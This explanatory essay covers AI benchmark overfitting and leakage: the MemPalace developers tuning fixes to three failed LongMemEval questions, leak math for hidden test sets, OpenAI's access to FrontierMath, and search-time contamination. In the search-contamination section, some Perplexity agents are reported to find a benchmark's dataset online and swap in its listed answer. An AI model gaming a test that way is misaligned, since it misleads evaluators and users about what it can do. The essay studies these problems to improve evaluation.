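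Average scores are more informative than ranks. If private scores are lower for most entries, the private test data may be harder, or many teams may have overfitted in the same way. If the average is unchanged and only the public leaders fall, an organizer should first estimate how far they would fall by luck alone. A larger drop than that, especially among teams that submitted many times, is better evidence that they tuned their entries to the public score.

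## A documented case: MemPalace and the LongMemEval questions

Outsiders usually have to infer from scores how developers tuned a system, but the developers of MemPalace wrote down that they had repaired it for three particular public questions. MemPalace is an open-source program that stores and searches a user's conversations with AI assistants. Its developers released it in April 2026, claiming a perfect score on the LongMemEval benchmark, and the project carried the name of the actress Milla Jovovich. Penfield, which is developing a rival memory system, reports in *Milla Jovovich just released an AI memory system* that the launch post had over 1.5 million views within a day.

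### Finding a session and answering the question

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 questions that test how well a chat assistant remembers earlier conversations. Each question has its own history, which in the version MemPalace used is about 50 separate conversations, or sessions, totaling about 115,000 tokens. The evidence for the answer is in up to six of these sessions, often mentioned in passing. For example, a user mentions working 40 hours a week in one session and, while asking for help with a résumé in another, mentions working ten extra hours in peak season. The question is how long the user's peak-season week is, and the answer is 50 hours.

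In the full test, a system searches the history and writes an answer, which an LLM judge marks. Wu and colleagues also labelled the sessions that contain the evidence, so developers can score the search alone. MemPalace's developers scored only the search, and counted a question as a success if at least one labelled session was among the top five results, a measure called recall_any@5. In the example, finding the session about the 40-hour week would earn full credit, although nobody could work out the answer from that session alone. Penfield notes that MemPalace's test program also calculates a stricter score, which requires every labelled session, but that the project reported the lenient one.

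The lenient measure makes questions with more evidence sessions easier. Five sessions picked at random from 50 would include a question's only evidence session 10 percent of the time, but at least one of four evidence sessions 35 percent of the time. This may be why MemPalace's plain search scored higher on questions that draw on several sessions (98.5 percent) than on the three types that need only one (92.9 to 95.7 percent). The scores come from MemPalace's *Benchmarks*, an older documentation page on a site that the project doesn't currently list as official.

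A recall score doesn't measure answer accuracy. Even when Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the evidence sessions, it answered at most 92.4 percent of the questions correctly. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) lists MemPalace's answer accuracy as about 67 percent and its recall as 96.6 percent. Answer accuracy also depends on which model reads the sessions, so it doesn't measure the search alone.

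Recall is not always higher than answer accuracy, contrary to the claim in Vectorize's *MemPalace Benchmarks Debunked*. (Vectorize sells a competing memory product, Hindsight.) In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments with longer histories, recall in the top five was 58.2 percent, but GPT-4o answered 61.5 percent of the questions correctly. Part of the evidence is probably enough to answer some questions.

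### From 96.6 to 100 percent

MemPalace's first score came from a plain search. An embedding model compared the question with every session, and the program returned the five closest. This found evidence for 483 of the 500 questions, or 96.6 percent. The search did not use the "wings" and "rooms" into which MemPalace sorts conversations. Dey and Viradecha report that recall fell to 89.4 percent when rooms influenced the ranking. The first score therefore mainly reflects the performance of a standard embedding model.

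The developers then added rules that favour sessions containing the question's keywords, favour sessions from around the right date, and recognize statements of preference. They also had Claude Haiku, a small commercial language model, read the top 20 sessions and move the best one up. With this reranker and the third version of the rules, the search missed three questions. The developers examined those three, wrote a fix for each, and ran the same 500 questions again.

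The table's scores for the first two versions of the rules come from Hebb Mind's *LongMemEval*, a page by another competing project. The numbers of misses are calculated from the percentages.

| Version | Reranker | Questions | Recall | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | None | 500 | 96.6% | 17 |
| Rules, version 1 | None | 500 | 97.8% | 11 |
| Rules, version 2 | None | 500 | 98.4% | 8 |
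| Rules, version 3 | Haiku | 500 | 99.4% | 3 |
| Rules, version 4, with the three fixes | Haiku | 500 | 100% | 0 |
| Rules, version 4 | minimax-m2.7 | 500 | 99.2% | 4 |
| Rules, version 4 | None | 450 | 98.4% | 7 |

A copy of MemPalace's benchmark notes includes the run in which minimax-m2.7, a different language model, replaced Haiku as the reranker. The change lowered the score by four questions, one more than the three fixes had gained, so the perfect score also depended on using Haiku.

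### Three fixes for three questions

Penfield describes each fix and the question that prompted it. One question contained a phrase in single quotation marks, so the developers added a boost for quoted phrases. This fix is the most likely to help with other questions, because someone who quotes a phrase usually wants the conversation that contains it, but an embedding model may rank a session with different words higher. However, the rule has no effect on questions without quotation marks, and people seldom use them when asking an assistant about their own past.

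A second question was about someone named Rachel, so the developers added a boost for people's names. Names are useful search terms, so this rule should also help with some new questions. If a user mentioned Rachel in only one session, the boost singles out that session. But if Rachel is the user's manager and appears in half the sessions, the boost raises the rank of all of them, and it could push out a session that contains the answer but where the user calls her only "my boss".

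The third question was about a high school reunion, so the developers added patterns for phrases such as "I still remember" and "when I was in high school". The first could help with other questions about memories. The second is much narrower, like the university assistant's rule for "field trips", and would miss a user who wrote "back in tenth grade" or "at my old school".

In the benchmark notes that Penfield quotes, the developers call this step "teaching to the test" because they had designed the fixes around the exact failures instead of looking for general patterns. A fix designed this way can still be useful, but rerunning the same 500 questions couldn't show whether these three fixes were.

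Some evidence suggests that rules of this kind help on another benchmark. On LoCoMo, a set of 1,986 questions about long conversations, a fifth version of the rules raised recall in the top ten from 60.3 to 88.9 percent without using a language model. However, LoCoMo's questions are also public, and the developers had changed the rules since the fourth version, so the gain can't be credited to the three fixes.

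### The criticism and the revised README

MemPalace's launch README, the project's introductory page, called it the highest-scoring AI memory system ever benchmarked. The page listed the 100 percent score above those of rival systems without mentioning the three fixes. Criticism came within a day. Dey and Viradecha summarize an audit that the user dial481 filed as issue 29 in the project's repository. They report that the maintainers acknowledged all six of its points, including that the 100 percent had taken several rounds of testing and repair. Dey and Viradecha describe dial481 as an independent researcher, but the same account hosts an audit of LoCoMo that Penfield says it maintains.

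Critics also challenged a score of 100 percent on LoCoMo, which can be explained without overfitting. The developers let the search return up to 50 sessions, but no LoCoMo conversation has more than 32. The search therefore always returned the whole conversation, and a language model then picked out the relevant session.

On 7 April, the day after the launch post, the developers accepted in a note added to the README that critics had found "real problems" (MemPalace, 2026, preserved copy). The page still claimed the highest LongMemEval score ever published. A week later, the developers rewrote the benchmark tables. MemPalace's *History, Corrections, and Public Notices* (2026) explains that the old tables had put MemPalace's recall in the same column as other systems' answer accuracy, and that two of the rivals' figures had no published source.

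This mistake distorted the comparison far more than the three fixes did. The fixes added 0.6 points, while recall and answer accuracy can differ by tens of points. *RippleMem* (2026) offers a fairer comparison, because it measured answer accuracy on LoCoMo for both its own system and MemPalace, using the same embedding model, answering model and judge. RippleMem scored 87.14 percent and MemPalace 86.69 percent, although MemPalace gave the answering model about five times as much text.

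The revised MemPalace README leads with the 96.6 percent score from plain search and no longer compares the system with rivals. It lists the reranked score only as at least 99 percent. The developers say they don't advertise 100 percent because they gained the last 0.6 points by inspecting specific wrong answers.

### The score on 450 other questions

The revised README also reports 98.4 percent on 450 questions, with the other 50 reserved for tuning, and calls this "the honest generalisable figure". Vectorize also accepts this figure as honest, and MemPalace's older documentation page claims it confirms that the improvements generalize, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks.

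Accounts differ on whether this score involved a language model. The README lists it as needing none, but Dey and Viradecha mark it as requiring one, and the copied benchmark notes associate it with one "in the loop". The other results support the README. With Haiku as the reranker, the fourth version of the rules succeeded on all 500 questions, including these 450. With minimax-m2.7, it missed four of the 500, fewer than the seven misses behind the 98.4 percent. Unless results vary between runs, the score must come from a version without either reranker.

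On the 450 questions, the system scored 100 percent with the Haiku reranker and 98.4 percent without it. The 1.6-point difference is therefore the effect of the reranker, not a gap between public and hidden scores. A check for overfitting would compare scores on the 50 tuning questions with scores on the other 450, using the same reranker for both or none at all. With Haiku, both scores are 100 percent, but this isn't evidence against overfitting, because the developers had repaired the only three failures.

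The README doesn't give the date of the split, but the numbers make it unlikely that the developers drew it at random before they knew the failures. If they had picked 50 of the 500 questions at random, the chance that all three failed questions were among them would be

(50/500) × (49/499) × (48/498) ≈ 0.00095,

or about one in 1,000. Perhaps they put the failed questions in the tuning part afterwards, or chose the 50 in some other non-random way. Otherwise, at least one of the three was among the 450, and the developers had tuned the system on a question they called held-out.

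If the developers moved the three questions that the reranked system had got wrong out of the held-out set, the remaining 450 are slightly easier than the full set. The 450 are also held out only from the last three fixes. The scores for earlier versions appear to cover all 500 questions, so the developers could have chosen keyword and date rules that suited the 450. All the questions were public throughout, so this is at best a held-out set, not a hidden one.

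The score has a standard error of about 0.6 points and a 95 percent confidence interval from about 97 to 99 percent. The interval accounts for chance variation in which 450 questions were drawn, but not for the effect of choosing rules that had worked on those questions. It is also too wide to reveal an effect as small as that of the three fixes.

The second version of the rules scored 98.4 percent on all 500 questions without a reranker, before the developers wrote the fixes. The fourth version got the same score on 450 questions, which is therefore no evidence that the fixes helped with questions other than the three that prompted them. It doesn't show that they failed to help, either, because the two scores cover different sets of questions. A direct test would run the third and fourth versions without a reranker on the same 450 questions.

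New questions would be better still. If the fixes helped with 0.6 percent of new questions, as they did with the old ones, and did no harm, 1,000 new questions would produce about six improvements, roughly the fewest that a significance test could distinguish from chance. An evaluator could learn more from fewer questions by writing some that trigger each rule: questions with quoted phrases, about people who appear in one session or in many, and about school memories in varied wording. Comparing the third and fourth versions on these would show which rules find the right session more often and which push it down the list. To estimate the effect on overall accuracy, the evaluator would also need to know how often real users ask such questions.

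## How hidden probes leak, and what a leak does to the gap

MemPalace's developers could write fixes for three questions because they could read all 500. Hidden probes prevent such fixes only while they stay hidden. When some leak, the hidden score rises towards the public one, which shrinks the gap that should reveal overfitting.

Let a be a system's accuracy on probes that its developers know and have tuned it to, and b its accuracy on probes they don't know. The public score is then a. If a share λ of the hidden probes has leaked and the developers have tuned to those too, the hidden score is λa + (1 − λ)b, and the gap is

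G = a − [λa + (1 − λ)b] = (1 − λ)(a − b).

If a fraction λ of the hidden probes leaks, the gap shrinks to (1 − λ) of its former size. Suppose a system scores 95 percent on probes it was tuned on and 70 percent on unknown ones. Without a leak, the gap is 25 points. If 60 percent of the hidden probes leak, the hidden score rises to 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 70 = 85 percent, and the gap falls to 10 points.

An evaluator who sees the scores 95 and 85 can't work backwards from them, because different combinations of leakage and true ability produce the same pair:

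| Share of hidden probes leaked | Accuracy on unknown probes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 85% |
| 20% | 82.5% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 60% | 70% |
| 80% | 45% |

A small gap therefore means either little overfitting or a leaked hidden set, and the two scores alone can't show which.

The formula assumes that the public and hidden sets are equally hard and that a leaked probe helps as much as a public one. Questions leaked without answers often help less. If questions alone bring half the gain, a 60 percent leak of them changes the gap as much as a 30 percent leak of questions with answers.

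An evaluator who suspects a leak can write a third set of probes. If P is the public score, H the score on the old hidden set and F the score on the fresh one, then

λ = (H − F)/(P − F).

Scores of 95, 85 and 70 give 15/25, or 60 percent. With 100 probes in each set, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 27 to 93 percent, so the evaluator would learn that there was a leak but little about its size. The fresh probes also must be as hard as the old ones, which the evaluator can check with an untuned reference system.

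### Probes logged during testing

The owner of a commercial model can log the probes that evaluators send to it. Truong and colleagues compare this risk with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A student remembers at most a few questions and can tell few people about them, whereas a company's servers receive every question word for word each time anyone runs the test on its model.

The first test is still clean because the model was finished before the questions arrived. Only the company's later models can benefit from them. The log also contains no answer key, so someone would have to solve the questions first, which is easy for school arithmetic but hard for research mathematics.

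ARC Prize asks companies to retain no data. Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluation services, goes further and blocks models from its private SEAL leaderboards if they may have seen the prompts in earlier tests, according to Truong and colleagues. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude a company's next model until Scale AI wrote new questions.

### Repeated scored submissions

A developer can also learn about a hidden set from its scores, without seeing a question, as the majority-vote attack on leaderboards showed. Testing many versions and publishing only the top scorer is enough to inflate a score. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers, and published only the strongest. If all 27 were equally good and their scoring errors were independent, the top scorer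 would land on average about two standard errors above its true level.

The dilution formula doesn't describe this case, because no particular probe has become known. Luck spread over the whole set inflates the hidden score, which still narrows the gap with the public score.

### Sponsor access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, and Epoch uses it to compare OpenAI's models with those of other companies.

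Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the 300 problems it first commissioned and has the solutions to all but a planned holdout of 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement, and many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know the details. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material, and one reader replied that Epoch should get it in writing.

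Even if OpenAI keeps its promise not to train on the FrontierMath problems, developers could still use the scores to choose between versions of a model, or adjust a harness after reading the failures.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives a later account of OpenAI's access to the problems. OpenAI had all 290 of the non-public problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had 28 of 48 problems, with solutions, and Epoch held out the other 20 entirely. The two holdouts offer different protection because OpenAI could in principle have hired mathematicians to solve the 53 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 for which it lacked only the solutions.

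Even the 20 fully held-out problems had to pass through OpenAI's computers during testing. For the run in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website because its usual software connection kept timing out. The holdout's protection therefore depended on OpenAI's conduct as well as Epoch's secrecy, though this doesn't show that OpenAI kept the problems.

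Epoch AI has published separate results for the two parts. The GPT-5 Pro figures, from its *FrontierMath Tier 4*, count every problem the model solved in at least one of two runs.

| Model and problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
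| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

In Tier 4, all three OpenAI models did worse on the problems OpenAI could see, whereas tuning to those problems should have made them do better. For GPT-5.4 Pro, Epoch AI reports that neither difference is statistically significant. An exact test on the model's Tier 4 figures also falls just short of significance, since a difference at least this unlikely would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. The same test on GPT-5.2 Pro's results gives about 3 percent.

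The three Tier 4 results aren't three separate pieces of evidence, because all the models faced the same 48 problems. Most likely, the 20 held-out problems happen to be easier for language models. That would also make overfitting harder to see. For example, if an OpenAI model without special access would have scored 35 points higher on the held-out problems, an observed difference of 30 points would hide a five-point advantage from access. Epoch could test whether the held-out problems are easier by splitting the scores of other companies' models in the same way, since those companies never had the solutions.

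The ten-point difference in Tiers 1 to 3 is in the direction overfitting would produce. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −5 to 25 points, so it is compatible with both no effect and a large one. A leak of the 53 held-out questions would also have narrowed the difference.

OpenAI's own FrontierMath scores can't settle the matter. Epoch AI took no part in those runs, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists other reasons OpenAI's scores might differ from Epoch's, including a more powerful harness, more computing time and a different set of problems (180 instead of 290).

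### Answers found online during the test

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) use *search-time contamination* to mean retrieving clues that are online only because they come from the test set. Retrieving answers to the public probes raises the public score and creates a gap without any tuning, while retrieving answers to the hidden probes narrows the gap.

Han and colleagues at Scale AI tested three search agents from Perplexity on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, SimpleQA has short factual questions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. For every answer, they recorded which web pages the agent had retrieved. They flagged a question if any of those pages was on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, and had the benchmark's name in its address.

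This check flagged about 3.4 percent of HLE questions, 1 percent of SimpleQA questions and 2 to 4 percent of GPQA questions, depending on the agent. In some logs, the agent noted that it had found the dataset, then replaced its own answer with the one listed there. The check can undercount leaks because it misses copies on other sites. It can also overcount them because it doesn't test whether the page contained the answer. For HLE, it searched addresses for the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete".

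On HLE, Sonar Pro scored more than 10 points higher on flagged questions, and Sonar Deep Research scored more than 20 points higher. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15 points. This is much better evidence than the first comparison because the questions stayed the same.

The effect on a total score is small. If accuracy falls by 15 points on 3.4 percent of the questions, the HLE score falls by about half a point. Han and colleagues point out that even small differences matter on such benchmarks, citing o3's 2.2-point lead over another OpenAI model. A half-point drop wouldn't erase that lead, but it could change the order of models with closer scores.

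They also changed which sources the agents could use for every question:

- With no search at all, accuracy on HLE and SimpleQA was far lower. For Sonar Deep Research, search roughly tripled the HLE score.
- With only Hugging Face blocked, accuracy on those two benchmarks fell modestly.
- When the agents could use only pages from before the benchmark's release, scores on the two were again lower than with unrestricted search, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE.
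- On GPQA, none of these changes made much difference, probably because the models could answer most of the questions they got right without searching.

The third result suggests that pages published after the release helped the agents. Some of those pages may have contained copied questions, and others ordinary new information. Perplexity's date filter depends on each page's own metadata, so it may have removed too few pages or too many.

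### Medical questions

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the contents of retrieved pages as well as their addresses. They distinguish three events: a search returns addresses associated with a benchmark, a page contains the question or its source passage, and a page contains both the question and its answer. They had a language model read each page to detect the third. Checked against human labels on one benchmark, the model found 83 percent of the true cases and raised no false alarms.

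They ran Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch agent on six sets of medical questions. The shares of retrieved answers below are calculated from their counts.

| Questions | Answer retrieved | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
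| HLE, medical part | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and exam-preparation sites have copied its questions widely. The agent was right about 95 percent of the time when it found an answer on one of these sites, and about 85 percent of the time on the remaining questions. If the leaked questions were otherwise as hard as the rest, the leak added about two and a half points to the total. Search as a whole added 15 points, so most of the gain must have come from something else, presumably in large part from the medical information that a search agent is supposed to find.

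Wang and colleagues report that contamination can raise scores by up to 4 percent on the HLE questions. This figure matches the difference between the agent's overall HLE score, 24.8 percent, and its score on questions where no suspicious address came up, 20.8 percent. But they also found that such addresses are a poor sign of whether an agent benefits, because on two of the six benchmarks, accuracy was lower when they came up. The agent found actual answers to only three of the 149 HLE questions, which could have added two points at most, though a few undetected cases might raise that limit slightly.

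A high rate of leakage can also have almost no effect on the score. For 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited a page that contained both the question and the answer. It scored 99 percent with search and 97 percent without. In the dilution formula, λ was large, but a and b were almost equal because the model could already answer nearly every question without search.

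Restricting an agent to reputable sources doesn't necessarily prevent leaks. Valyu, an agent that seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to the MedQA questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78 percent. A doctor with such a question would want an assistant to find the article, so calling this contamination makes much less sense if the test is meant to measure research than if it is meant to measure reasoning.

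Epoch AI allows web search on FrontierMath because the problems aren't public and mathematicians may look things up. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint with a shortcut. This is not contamination by Han and colleagues' definition, because the preprint existed long before the benchmark. The problem was easier than its author thought, at least for someone able to find the preprint.

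### Which remedy closes which route

No single precaution closes all four routes:

| Remedy | Logging during tests | Repeated submissions | Sponsor access | Answers online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probes each round | Protects later rounds | Removes what developers learned in earlier rounds | Works only if the sponsor doesn't get the new probes | Works until someone posts them |
| Testing offline in a closed environment | Closes it | No effect | No effect | Closes it |
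| Limited feedback | No effect | Slows it | No effect | No effect |
| Marker strings | Little effect | No effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Retiring exposed probes | Works if the evaluator knows what was logged | No single probe to retire | Leaves only the sponsor's blind spot | Works once someone finds the copy |

New probes are the most general remedy and the most expensive. They also make scores from different rounds difficult to compare, since one round may be harder than another. Repeating some old probes in each round would make comparison easier, but old probes are the most likely to have leaked.

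For closed testing, either the company must hand over its model or the evaluator must find a place to test it that both trust. Vendors have for years submitted face recognition software to NIST, which tests it on images they never see. For search agents, Wang and colleagues recommend a fixed collection of documents that every agent searches. This keeps agents from finding copied answers if someone has removed them from the collection, but it no longer tests how well an agent handles the open web.

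Limited feedback, as in the Ladder and Thresholdout, does nothing about a question that is already in a server log.

Marker strings, or canary strings, are unusual character sequences that benchmark makers put in their files so that AI developers can find the files and leave them out of training data. They work only if every copy includes the string and every developer filters for it. Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA with the string removed. Access to the official versions of both was restricted on Hugging Face, but anyone with access could upload an open copy. Han and colleagues asked for several of these copies to be taken down or restricted, but such requests help only with copies that someone has noticed.

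Retiring leaked probes shrinks the test and makes its score less precise. If 60 of 100 probes have leaked, the standard error for a system with 70 percent accuracy is about 7.2 points on the remaining 40, compared with 4.6 points on the full set. An evaluator may still want to run the retired probes separately, because a much higher score on them than on the rest would suggest that developers had used the leak.

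Evaluators can also block known sources and inspect what an agent retrieved. Han and colleagues recommend several layers of these checks, because a list of blocked sites will always be incomplete. Both teams want developers to publish full search records so others can check for contamination, but Han and colleagues acknowledge that published records can contain the test questions and so spread them further.

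Another option is to ask questions whose answers nobody knows. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems describes unsolved mathematics problems, each with a program that checks proposed solutions. Epoch charges for the checking programs but promises uniform terms and no exclusive rights. There is no solution to leak, and a solution that passes a sound check is a real result however the developers obtained it. But such problems can't measure systems too weak to solve any of them, and each solved problem leaves one fewer for the next test.

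### Errors in secret questions

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were correct. A month later, Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42 percent. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4.

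Epoch had announced the benchmark in November 2024, so it published scores based on faulty problems for about a year and a half. Developers and journalists used those scores but could check only the few questions that Epoch had made public. Outsiders could audit MemPalace's claims because the LongMemEval questions and the project's notes were public, though publishing such material doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it.

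Errors in the hidden answer key can produce a gap without any overfitting. Suppose a share e of the hidden probes has wrong answers in the key and the public probes have none. A system with a true accuracy of p then scores about (1 − e)p on the hidden set, because it gets no credit for correct answers to the faulty probes. The gap is about ep. If a tenth of the hidden probes have errors and true accuracy is 80 percent, the gap is about eight points.

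The FrontierMath comparisons in the earlier table all used the first version. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems after those tests. If faulty problems were more common among the 28 that OpenAI could see, the errors could explain part of the models' lower scores on those 28. Rescoring the same runs with the corrected problems would show how much.

The errors in the old answer key could help to detect misuse, because a model that had learned the solutions would sometimes give the key's wrong answers. A single match proves little, since models sometimes make the same mistakes as a problem's author on their own. But if OpenAI's models gave the old wrong answers more often on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the held-out ones, and other companies' models didn't, ordinary mistakes would be an unlikely explanation.

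### Private content with public design

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design, with the SAT as their main model. The College Board, which runs the SAT, keeps current questions confidential but publishes test specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST's face recognition tests come close to this approach, since the agency hides the images and reports errors in detail, including differences between demographic groups.

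Stanford's HELM benchmark publishes nearly all its questions and results so that anyone can check them, but withholds some medical items to protect patients. Supporters of full openness would handle contamination by continually adding new questions, while supporters of full secrecy think models can memorize so much that secrecy has to take priority over reproducibility.

Truong and colleagues support their position with economic models in which an evaluator sets a rule and a developer responds to it. One result, from Ederer, Holden and Meyer, concerns hidden weights. Suppose a benchmark combines accuracy and citation quality, and a developer has ten weeks, with each week of work raising one of the two by a point. If accuracy counts for 80 percent, the developer will spend all ten weeks on it and raise the combined score by eight points. If the evaluator instead announces that the weights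 will be either 80/20 or 20/80, with equal chances, ten weeks on accuracy will add either eight points or two, while five weeks on each will add five either way. The average is the same, so a developer who dislikes risk will improve both.

That result holds only if the developer is risk-averse and knows better than the evaluator which improvements are easy to make. Braverman and Garg's result supports adding randomness to the scoring itself. A hidden set with fixed questions adds little randomness, because the same system gets nearly the same score each time, so their result is a better argument for changing the questions than for hiding them.

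Other models in the same literature show disadvantages of secrecy. In one, groups of participants pool what they have learned about a hidden rule, and the groups with more information improve more. For benchmarks, this would favour developers with many submissions or good contacts. In another, hiding the rule makes the evaluator's decisions less accurate, because the evaluator misjudges what participants believe about it. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusions depend on the assumptions, above all whether participants respond by gaming the test or by improving. None of these models was built for AI benchmarks, so they show that secrecy can help, but not how much it helps in practice.

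The line between content and design is also less clear than the proposal suggests. Truong and colleagues count the rule for matching answers and the method for combining scores as content, to be kept private, but elsewhere they list scoring criteria among the things to publish. A benchmark maker would have to decide which scoring details outsiders need to interpret a result, and developers could tune to any details that were published.

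Publishing the design wouldn't have revealed FrontierMath's errors. Epoch already publishes its prompt, scoring procedure, code and twelve sample problems, and none of these shows whether the answer to a hidden problem is right. Independent mathematicians could check the hidden problems under a confidentiality agreement. Epoch could also publish each set of problems once a new one has replaced it, so that anyone could check past scores for errors. But a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so replacing the whole set regularly would be very expensive.
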